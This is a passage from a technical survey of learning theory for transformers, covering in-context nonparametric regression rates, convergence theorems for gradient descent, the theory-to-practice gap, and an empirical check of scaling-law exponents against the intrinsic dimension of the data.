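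The average in step 3 points roughly in the direction of h, because tokens whose vectors ψ(v) point that way are more likely to appear. The vectors ψ(v) must be spread almost evenly over the sphere so that their components in other directions cancel.

Softmax suits step 3 well. All embedded contexts have the same norm, so the softmax of their scaled inner products gives weights that fall with distance, as in Shi and Liao's network. Statisticians call an average with such weights a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Shi and Liao's network stores its centres and values in its parameters, whereas here they come from the document.

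The model still describes real text poorly. Since g and h are bounded, every token has a probability within a constant factor of 1/V at every position, whereas almost all tokens are practically impossible at any given position in a real sentence. Kong and colleagues say the model is not meant for generating text. The theorem also assumes that the network is trained only on the last token of each document, while practical training uses every position. They leave open whether using every position would allow g to be learned faster. They prove no lower bound, so the four terms may not be the best possible.

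### When the prompt is the data set

In-context regression is the task of learning a new function from examples in a prompt that contains no language. The prompt consists of n examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a query x, where each $x_i$ has d coordinates and $y_i$ equals $f(x_i)$ plus noise. Each example is one token. The network must predict f(x) without any change to its weights, even though f differs from prompt to prompt. Pretraining uses m such prompts, also called tasks.

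The transformer must therefore approximate an estimator instead of f, that is, an algorithm that turns a data set and a query into a prediction. As a function, this estimator has about n(d + 1) input variables, and the Hölder rates for that many variables would be useless. But it has a short description and treats all examples alike, regardless of their order.

A network can learn a good estimator during pretraining, but not which $f$ the next prompt will contain. Seo and Kim (2026) prove in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* that, for a general class of regression problems, no amount of pretraining improves the worst-case rate. For Hölder functions that rate is $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the minimax rate for a sample of size $n$.

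*Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) showed that transformers can nearly reach the minimax rate. Its network represents f as a sum of fixed wavelets built from splines and estimates the coefficients from the prompt, according to *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026). The network needs on the order of $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ parameters. A grid fine enough for the minimax rate has the same number of cells, so the network is about as large as one that stores a single f. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) instead used the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which is optimal for β at most 1, in a network with on the order of n parameters.

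Ching and colleagues reduce the number of parameters to order log n, for every β > 0. Their network approximates a local polynomial estimator, which fits a polynomial only to the examples near the query. Let $u_i=(x_i-x)/h$, and give example i the weight

$$k_i=\max(0,\,1-\|u_i\|_1)^2,$$

where $\|u\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The estimator chooses the coefficients $c_\alpha$ that minimise

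$$\sum_{i=1}^n k_i\Big(y_i-\sum_{|\alpha|\le p}c_\alpha u_i^\alpha\Big)^2,\qquad p=\lceil\beta\rceil ,$$

and returns $c_0$, the value of the fitted polynomial at the query.

The bandwidth is $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, which is 0.1 for d = 2, β = 1 and n = 10,000. Ignoring constants, about 100 examples then lie within h of the query. Averaging the noise over them leaves a variance of about 0.01, and the squared error from approximating f by a polynomial is also about $h^2=0.01$.

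The first three blocks of the network compute the $u_i$ and the square roots of the weights. The square roots are piecewise linear, so ReLU layers can compute them exactly. The next $O(\log n)$ blocks approximate the monomials $u_i^\alpha$ by repeated multiplication, then multiply these monomials and the $y_i$ by the square roots of the weights. This gives a matrix $A$ of kernel-weighted monomials and a vector $b$ of weighted responses, leaving $\|b-Ac\|^2$ to be minimised over $c$.

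A formula for the minimum exists, but it requires inverting a matrix. The network uses gradient descent instead, repeating the update

$$c\;\leftarrow\;c-\eta A^\top(Ac-b)$$

with a fixed step size η. Attention computes the sum over the examples in $A^\top(Ac-b)$. After suitable scaling, the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$ lie between two positive constants with high probability, so each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed factor. If the eigenvalues lie between 1/2 and 2, for example, the best step size is 0.8 and the factor is 0.6. Fourteen steps then reduce the error a thousandfold, and 28 steps a millionfold. An error of 1/n therefore takes only on the order of log n steps.

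### Why order log n parameters are enough

In ordinary regression, the weights have to store f, which takes at least order $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}$ bits by the counting bound. When regression is done in context, the examples in the prompt provide the information about f, and the weights store only the estimation procedure. The same weights process every example, so a longer prompt doesn't require a wider network. The network becomes deeper only because greater accuracy takes more multiplications and more gradient steps.

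The number of parameters per block does not depend on n, but it can be large. With three covariates and β = 3, the polynomial has 20 coefficients, the token vectors have length 51 and the feedforward layers have 2,142 hidden units, so each block has about 228,000 parameters. The theorem does not specify the constant in the number of blocks.

A small network also needs fewer pretraining tasks. The class has on the order of log n parameters, and each adds order $(\log n)^2$ to the metric entropy, much as in Lai and Sun's class. The cost of choosing a network from m tasks is thus about $(\log n)^3/m$. It stays below the minimax rate if

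$$m\;\ge\;C\,n^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}(\log n)^3 ,$$

and the empirical risk minimiser then has an excess risk of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, with no additional logarithm.

The next table compares the three results, using Ching and colleagues' figures for the earlier papers. The last column is for d = 2, β = 1 and n = 10,000, and includes logarithms but not constants.

| Work | Parameters | Pretraining tasks | Tasks in the example |
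|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki | $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$ | $n^{(2\beta+2d)/(2\beta+d)}\log n$ | 9 million |
| Shen, Hsu and colleagues | n | $n^{(6\beta+d)/(2\beta+d)}\log n$ | 900 million |
| Ching and colleagues | log n | $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}(\log n)^3$ | 100,000 |

The theorem of Ching and colleagues assumes bounded noise and covariates that have the same distribution in every task, with a density between two positive constants. It also holds for an approximate minimiser whose training error is within order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ of the minimum.

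The network keeps both residual connections but uses linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights without a softmax. Two softmax layers followed by on the order of $\log n$ feedforward layers can imitate one layer of linear attention, so a softmax transformer needs on the order of $(\log n)^2$ layers.

Attention plays a limited role in these algorithms. Seo and Kim also fit local polynomials, and in their softmax construction attention only copies the query to all the examples and averages over them uniformly. The feedforward layers decide which examples are close to the query. Such a network is small because all tokens share the same weights. None of these papers proves that another architecture with shared weights and some way of averaging would need more parameters or more tasks.

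Ching and colleagues also trained a network with 12 blocks on random functions of three variables, using prompts of n = 15 to 35 examples. Its error varied with n much like that of a local cubic estimator tuned by cross-validation, but was lower at every n tested. The transformer had an advantage, because it was pretrained on functions from the same distribution as the test functions. It was also trained on 32 million prompts, whereas the theorem's formula gives about 1,000 for n = 35, ignoring an unspecified constant.

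### Manifolds, shared directions and generated samples

The minimax rate is still slow with many covariates. For d = 10 and β = 1, halving the error takes 64 times as many examples in the prompt. Several papers from autumn 2026 look for structure that improves the rate.

Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, assume that every task depends on the same few directions. Each task's function has the form $f(x)=g(U^\top x)$, where the matrix $U$ reduces the $d$ covariates to $r$ numbers. Only $g$ changes from task to task, so the network can learn $U$ during pretraining. For $\beta$ at most 1, a prompt of $n$ examples then contributes an error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+r)}$, up to logarithms. With $d = 10$, $\beta = 1$ and $r = 2$, halving this error takes 4 times as many examples, instead of the 64 times as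 many it would take if $r$ were 10.

The construction has four blocks with n heads each, keeps the residual connections, and computes a Nadaraya–Watson estimator that measures distance only along the relevant directions. Its pretraining requirement is much heavier than that of Ching and colleagues. The error from pretraining on only m tasks is of order $nd^2/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, so for β = 1 and r = 2 the number of tasks must grow like n³. A prompt of 1,000 examples would require a billion tasks, even without the factor that depends on d.

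Shen and colleagues also examined attention scores in trained transformers, using functions of five variables that depend on two fixed directions, with 16 examples per prompt. The last layer's scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with the weights of a Gaussian kernel restricted to the two correct directions, and of 0.39 with those of a kernel that treats all directions alike. In a similar test with linear functions, the scores correlated almost as strongly with the restricted Gaussian kernel's weights (0.64) as with those of the appropriate least-squares method (0.66). The scores therefore show that the network found the directions, but they do not identify the algorithm it runs.

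Seo and Kim consider covariates that lie near a collection of separate manifolds, which may differ in dimension and smoothness. If manifold k contains a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has dimension $d_k$ and smoothness $\beta_k$, the minimax rate is

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,(n\pi_k)^{-2\beta_k/(2\beta_k+d_k)} .$$

Suppose that 90% of the data lie on a curve and 10% on a surface, with β = 1 on both. For n = 10,000, the curve contributes 0.0021 to the error and the surface 0.0032, so the surface contributes more despite having less data, because it is harder to estimate on. The number of manifolds may grow with n if they stay far enough apart for each local fit to use examples from only one of them.

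Their transformer first estimates the tangent plane at the query from the nearby covariates and then fits a polynomial in the coordinates of that plane. It reaches the minimax rate with depth of order log n, but its width is a power of n because it searches a fixed grid of possible planes and curvatures. For a surface in three-dimensional space and β = 2, the bound on the number of grid points is of order $n^{23}$. The weights also encode the dimension and smoothness of each manifold, so the transformer does not estimate them from the prompt.

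*Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies generation instead of prediction. The prompt contains n examples of the desired kind of output, and the network should produce a new one. The network is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps. If the examples fit two different tasks, the average of the two possible outputs may not be a valid output for either task. The right target is therefore the posterior predictive distribution, a mixture of the output distributions of all tasks, weighted by the probability of each task given the examples.

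Softmax computes these weights naturally. For each of a list of representative tasks, attention adds up the log-likelihoods of the n examples, and the softmax of the sums, after adding the log prior probabilities, gives the posterior probabilities by Bayes' rule. Fu and colleagues prove that, with enough pretraining and enough denoising steps, the generated distribution differs from that of the true task by order

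$$\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}$$

in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the worst case no generator can do better, even if it knows the family of tasks and how common each one is.

The output dimension does not appear in this exponent because the assumptions are much stronger than in Hölder regression. A parameter of fixed dimension identifies the task, and the output distribution varies smoothly with it. However, the construction needs a large network. With a three-dimensional parameter, Lipschitz dependence on it and a prompt of 100 examples, it already uses about 100,000 representative tasks, and this number grows roughly like n³.

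## Training and experiments: whether trained networks reach the rates

Most of the rates for fitted transformers assume that training finds the exact empirical risk minimiser. Real training uses some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Several theorems show that gradient descent can reach the minimum for feedforward networks with far more weights than samples. But such a network usually has many minimisers, and Kohler and Krzyżak (2024), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier*, cite their earlier proof that the resulting predictors can do badly on new data. A useful theorem therefore has to bound the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors for the same network.

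### Gradient descent on a vast number of transformers

Kohler and Krzyżak prove a theorem of this kind for classification. The labels are −1 and 1, and the probability of label 1 follows the hierarchical composition model, with Lipschitz steps and β ≥ 1. The attention is the variant of hard attention that Gurevych and colleagues used, which multiplies the selected value by its score. The classifier computes a weighted sum of M separate transformers,

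$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k f_k(x),\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k\le 1,$$

and predicts the sign of f(x). Training minimises the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting mistakes, as follows:

1. The outer weights $w_k$ start at zero. The algorithm draws all other weights uniformly from an interval whose length is a power of m.
2. A pruning step keeps a few randomly chosen weights in each row or column of the attention and feedforward matrices, between T + 1 and T + d + 1 of them, and sets the rest to zero for good.
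3. Gradient descent takes mM steps of size 1/(mM).
4. After each step, a projection restores the constraints on the outer weights and keeps the inner weights within a small fixed distance of their starting values.
5. The final classifier uses the weights from the step with the lowest training loss.

The excess misclassification probability is then at most a constant times

$$(\log m)^3\max_{(\beta,t)} m^{-\min\{\beta/(2(2\beta+t)),\,1/6\}} .$$

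For Lipschitz steps with two inputs, the exponent is 1/8, half of what Gurevych and colleagues prove for the empirical risk minimiser. Reducing the bound tenfold therefore takes 100 million times as much data, rather than 10,000 times. The exponent returns to 1/4 if the labels are nearly certain, meaning that one label is more than $m^{1/3}$ times as likely as the other, except with probability at most $m^{-1/3}$. At m = 1,000, the odds must exceed ten to one for at least 90% of inputs, and the condition gets stricter as m grows.

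The number of transformers M must grow faster than $e^{(\log m)^3\sqrt m}$. For only 100 samples, this expression is already about $10^{424}$.

M must be this large because the proof relies on a few of the random transformers starting close to a good one by chance. Suppose a good transformer has 50 nonzero weights, and each random weight has a 5% chance of landing close enough to the right value. A draw then succeeds with probability of about $10^{-65}$, so getting a few successes would typically take more than $10^{65}$ draws. Gradient descent only has to raise the outer weights of these transformers. With the inner weights fixed, this is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The cap on the sum of the outer weights keeps the estimation error at the level of a single transformer, however large M is.

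The theorem holds even if gradient descent never changes the inner weights, and Kohler and Krzyżak describe their method as "representation guessing and not representation learning". They compare its size with the over-parametrisation common in modern deep learning, but the resemblance is slight because practitioners train one softmax network, whose size is far from exponential in the sample size, and rely on training to change its attention weights.

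### All three errors for feedforward networks

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, the 2026 review by Jiao and colleagues, presents a similar regression theorem that Kohler and collaborators proved for sums of ReLU feedforward networks. The proof compares the trained network with an explicitly constructed approximation g, so it only has to show that the trained network fits the sample about as well as g, which is easier than showing that training finds the minimum.

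Again the networks start at random, and the inner weights stay within distance 1 of their starting values. The outer weights may be negative, but their absolute values add up to at most order $m^{D/(2(2\beta+D))}$. The proof finds many near-copies of each piece of g among the random networks and spreads that piece's coefficient evenly over them. With R copies, the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector falls by a factor of √R, which limits the damage when the inner weights drift. After $M^2m^2$ steps of size $1/(M^2m^2)$, the optimisation error is of order 1/m up to logarithms, and the excess risk for every β > 0 is at most of order

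$$(\log m)^5\, m^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)} .$$

The error bound for $m$ samples shrinks at the rate $m^{-\beta/(2\beta+D)}$, which has half the minimax exponent. The loss comes from the estimation error, which the proof bounds by the sum of the outer weights divided by $\sqrt m$. With $G$ cells per side, the total error bound is about $G^{-2\beta}+G^D/\sqrt m$, and balancing the two terms gives this rate. For $\beta = 1$ and $D = 8$, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with 32 times at the minimax rate.

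The number of networks must grow faster than $m^{c(\log m+1)}$ for some constant c, but this rate is far slower than the one Kohler and Krzyżak need for transformers. Each network has fixed width and only order log m layers, so there are fewer weights to guess. However, the fixed width is $18(s+D)^{D+1}$, or 2.4 billion for D = 8 and β = 1, and c must be large enough to account for guessing all the weights in a network that wide.

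Jiao and colleagues also report a sharper result for β ≥ 1/2. Sums of networks with the smooth logistic activation, trained by gradient descent without projections, reach an excess risk of order $m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D)+\delta}$ for any δ > 0. So for some feedforward architectures, gradient descent provably comes close to the minimax rate.

Like Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, these results carry over to a transformer if we freeze Lai and Sun's copying layer and train only the last feedforward part. For these results, that part must also use the architecture and training algorithm that the theorem prescribes. Since the attention weights are not trained, this argument leaves open whether gradient descent on the attention weights of a softmax transformer can reach the minimax rate for a Hölder class.

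### Approximations that no algorithm can find from samples

No training method can find certain good approximations, because the sample does not contain enough information. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) prove this for ReLU networks in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*. They consider all functions on the D-dimensional cube that networks approximate at a given rate, meaning that for every N, some network with at most N nonzero weights is within $N^{-\alpha}$ of the function at every point. An algorithm may choose m points, observe the function's exact values there, and perform any computation on them. It may also use randomness, so the setting includes stochastic gradient descent.

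Suppose the networks have at most L ≥ 3 layers and weights up to order $N^\theta$. The best possible worst-case error at a point then shrinks like $m^{-r}$, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent, with

$$r=\frac1D\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\theta L+\lfloor L/2\rfloor .$$

This formula comes from considering a narrow bump. Any m sample points leave a cell of side h, about $m^{-1/D}$, empty. A function with a bump only in that cell matches the zero function at every sample point, so an algorithm cannot distinguish the two. A network with N weights can produce slopes of order $N^\gamma$, and a bump in the class can have height $N^{-\alpha}$, so its width can be as small as $N^{-\alpha-\gamma}$. Setting this width equal to h gives a height of $m^{-r}$, and the algorithm cannot avoid an error of this order.

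For D = 8, α = 2, four layers and bounded weights, r is 1/16, so halving the error takes 65,536 times as many samples but only 1.4 times as many network weights. However large α is, r stays below 1/D, so an error of ε requires at least order $\varepsilon^{-D}$ samples. If the depth is unlimited, r is zero. Grohs and Voigtlaender add that limiting the norm of the weights, as weight decay does, does not remove the problem.

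The gap is much smaller for average error. If the depth may grow like a power of log N, the best squared error is between order $m^{-1}$ and order $m^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponents. Noise in the labels typically rules out rates faster than $m^{-1}$ in regression anyway. An algorithm with this accuracy exists, but Grohs and Voigtlaender stress that it may not be efficient. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) also studies this problem for neural operators, which are networks that map functions to functions.

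Lai and Sun's copying lemma implies that the class of functions that transformers approximate at rate $N^{-\alpha}$ is, up to constants, at least as rich as the class for which the lower bounds were proved, so the bounds also hold for transformers.

These results don't contradict the minimax theorems for Hölder functions, which restrict the target's smoothness directly and so exclude tall, narrow bumps. Grohs and Voigtlaender note that classical smoothness classes show no gap between approximation and sampling rates for polynomial approximation. A gap appears when a network stores its table in the digits of its weights. The transformer with floor activations needs only about $\varepsilon^{-4/\beta}$ parameters, but recovering an arbitrary Hölder function to within $\varepsilon$ still takes about $\varepsilon^{-D/\beta}$ exact samples.

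### A theory of scaling laws

Experiments on language models show smooth scaling laws, in which the test loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data or the number of parameters. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, try to predict the exponents from the dimension of the data.

Their theorem assumes that the inputs lie on a compact manifold of dimension $D_0$ with positive reach, inside a space of dimension D, and that f is Hölder on it with β at most 1. The labels are exact, $Y_i=f(X_i)$. For the empirical risk minimiser in a suitable class of transformers, the mean squared error is at most of order

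$$D\,D_0^2\,m^{-2\beta/(2\beta+D_0)},$$

up to logarithms and constants that depend on the manifold. A second theorem gives worst-case approximation error ε with on the order of $\log D_0$ blocks and $D_0\,\varepsilon^{-D_0/\beta}$ heads and tokens.

The network keeps both residual connections but, like Shi and Labate's, replaces each softmax weight with max(0, score). Each input coordinate becomes its own token, and many blank tokens provide workspace. To make one token read from exactly one other, a head adds a term that depends on their positions and subtracts a large constant. This makes all unwanted scores negative, so ReLU sets them to zero, and leaves the wanted score unchanged. The head can then use that score to multiply two numbers, as in the network of Gurevych and colleagues. The network projects x onto local coordinates of the manifold, multiplies one-dimensional bumps in pairs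 over about $\log_2 D_0$ blocks, and sums the products with stored function values.

Havrilla and Liao present the small number of blocks as a major advantage over feedforward ReLU networks, whose depth in Yarotsky's construction grows like log(1/ε). The transformer's total depth is independent of ε on the cube, but it still grows in the manifold theorem because the feedforward parts inside the blocks have depth of order log(1/ε).

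The predicted exponents come from the bound

$$\text{squared error}\;\lesssim\; N^{-2\beta/D_0}+\frac Nm ,$$

where N is the number of parameters. With plentiful data the first term dominates, which gives a model exponent of $2\beta/D_0$. Balancing the two terms gives a data exponent of $2\beta/(2\beta+D_0)$. Havrilla and Liao set β = 1, so the only unknown is $D_0$.

### The dimension of text and the measured exponents

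Text is a sequence of discrete symbols and has no obvious dimension, so Havrilla and Liao measure the dimension of a language model's internal vectors. They train a model with 125 million parameters, feed it a random stretch of 1,024 tokens from each test document, and keep 32 of the final-layer vectors, each with 768 entries. They then apply a standard maximum-likelihood estimator to batches of 4,096 vectors. The estimator uses the distances from each vector to its 20 nearest neighbours. These distances depend on the dimension because doubling the radius of a small ball on a $D_0$-dimensional surface multiplies the number of points inside by about $2^{D_0}$.

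For OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the estimated dimension is 15.56, which predicts a data exponent of 0.114. They measured the exponent by training models with 125 million parameters on amounts of data spanning three orders of magnitude and fitting a straight line to the test loss on logarithmic scales. They repeated this for SQL code and for TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. All three measured exponents lie between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions are within 0.02 of them, mostly too high. TinyStories has the lowest estimated dimension and the largest measured exponent, as the theory predicts.

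The model exponents fit less well. Havrilla and Liao's text describes the predictions as too low, but for GPT-2, an early family of OpenAI models, a dimension of 15.56 gives 0.129, well above the measured 0.076. They also eliminate $D_0$ from the two formulas, which leaves

$$\text{data exponent}=\frac{\text{model exponent}}{1+\text{model exponent}} ,$$

and test this relation on published exponents for GPT-2 and for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The following table recomputes the predictions from their formulas. For the last row, the paper gives 0.33, which does not follow from its own formula.

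| Predicted exponent | Calculated from | Prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, model size | estimated dimension 15.56 | 0.129 | 0.076 |
| GPT-2, data | model exponent 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| GPT-2, model size | data exponent 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Chinchilla, data | model exponent 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, model size | data exponent 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

If we solve for the dimension instead, GPT-2's model exponent implies $D_0\approx26$ and Chinchilla's implies $D_0\approx6$, although both families learned from large collections of general text. Part of the difference comes from how the curves were fitted. Even a perfect model has a positive loss, because the next word is partly unpredictable, and only the Chinchilla fit includes a constant for this minimum loss. Suppose the minimum is 1.7 and the excess above it halves from 2 to 1. The total loss falls only from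 3.7 to 2.7, so on log-log axes a line fitted to the total has less than half the slope of one fitted to the excess. The theorem bounds the excess, but Havrilla and Liao fit the total.

### What the match can show

The agreement for data exponents is weak evidence for the theory because the measured values vary little. Guessing 0.125 for every dataset would come within 0.025 of all three values. A measured exponent of 0.12 would be within about 0.02 of the theory's prediction for any estimated dimension from about 12 to 18. The theory's correct prediction that TinyStories has the largest exponent is some evidence for it, but a random ranking would get this right one time in three.

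Other formulas fit about as well. With exact labels, even copying the label of the nearest training point typically gives a squared error of order $m^{-2/D_0}$ for Lipschitz targets, which shrinks faster than the theorem's bound. For $D_0=15.56$, the exponents are 0.129 for copying and 0.114 for the theorem, a difference smaller than the tolerance of 0.02. The smoothness β is also a guess, as Havrilla and Liao acknowledge, and changing it from 1 to 0.8 lowers the predicted exponent to 0.093.

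The estimated dimension depends on the model that supplies the vectors. For OpenWebText, it rises from 15.56 to 18.68 when the vectors have 1,536 entries instead of 768. For the Pile, another large text collection, it rises from 15.56 with a model of 410 million parameters to 20.02 with one of 12.8 billion. Havrilla and Liao consider these values fairly stable, but the increase for the Pile lowers the predicted data exponent from 0.114 to 0.091, a change larger than their reported error. The theorem also concerns the dimension of the network's inputs, whereas these estimates use final-layer vectors, which are produced by training.

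The experiment also differs from the setting of the formula. The data exponent is derived for a model that grows with the sample, but all the models in the data experiment have 125 million parameters. For fixed N, the bound is a constant plus N/m, which has no region with slope 0.114. The network in the theorem is also far larger than the trained models. For $D_0=16$ and a billion samples, it needs on the order of 1.6 billion heads, while the trained models have 12 per layer. Finally, language models minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. Havrilla and Liao connect squared error to misclassification for two labels and leave cross-entropy to future work.

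The theorem gives an upper bound for the worst function in a class, and a particular target may be much easier. A match with the theorem's exponent therefore would not show that trained transformers attain the best possible rate for text.

### Attention weights that become local

Shi and Liao instead test whether training produces the mechanism in their proof, a softmax partition of unity in which attention weights fall off with distance from a set of centres.

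The inputs are points on a circle in the plane. Each of the eight targets is a random continuous function that is piecewise linear in the angle, with eight pieces. A single transformer fits all eight targets from 1,024 random inputs without noise. It has 128 tokens of dimension 16 and 3,020 parameters. One token receives the input, and the other 127 start as random trainable vectors with no assigned location. In the second block, the input token attends to these 127 tokens through one softmax head. This block has no residual connection and its feedforward layer does nothing, so the prediction is an attention-weighted average.

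Training used 14,000 updates with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and up to 400 steps of L-BFGS, which also uses curvature information. Afterwards, the mean squared error at 4,096 evenly spaced test points was 0.0009 of the targets' variance. The attention weights were spread widely over the circle at the start. After training, 25 tokens had substantial average weight. Many of them responded only to a short arc, with a roughly Gaussian profile, although nothing in the loss rewarded this localisation.

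To check whether the trained weights are useful for local approximation, Shi and Liao froze the attention and replaced the value of each token with a simple function fitted to the training data. The errors, again as fractions of the variance, were:

| Function attached to each token | Initial attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.551 | 0.125 |
| Affine function of x | 0.165 | 0.0066 |

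Training therefore made the attention weights much better suited to combining local fits. But the theorem's construction uses constants, which give an error about 140 times that of the trained network. The trained network's token values can vary with x, and they seem to do so. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of constants, because Shi and Liao fitted each token's function separately instead of choosing all of them jointly to minimise the final error.

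The architecture favours the result because the second block can only average. Local weights are also a natural solution on a circle, where a few dozen centres cover the whole space, and the experiment does not show that they would emerge with many input dimensions. One plot compares attention before and after training at a single input. Shi and Liao chose that input because the initial attention was most diffuse there, so the plot exaggerates the typical change.

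The reported results cover only one sample size and one network size, so the experiment does not test a rate. A test would have to vary the sample size m widely, because the exponents are small. For D = 8 and β = 1, a thousandfold increase in data reduces the error by a factor of 4.0 at the minimax exponent of 1/5, and by a factor of 2.2 at the exponent of 1/9 implied by the looser capacity bound.
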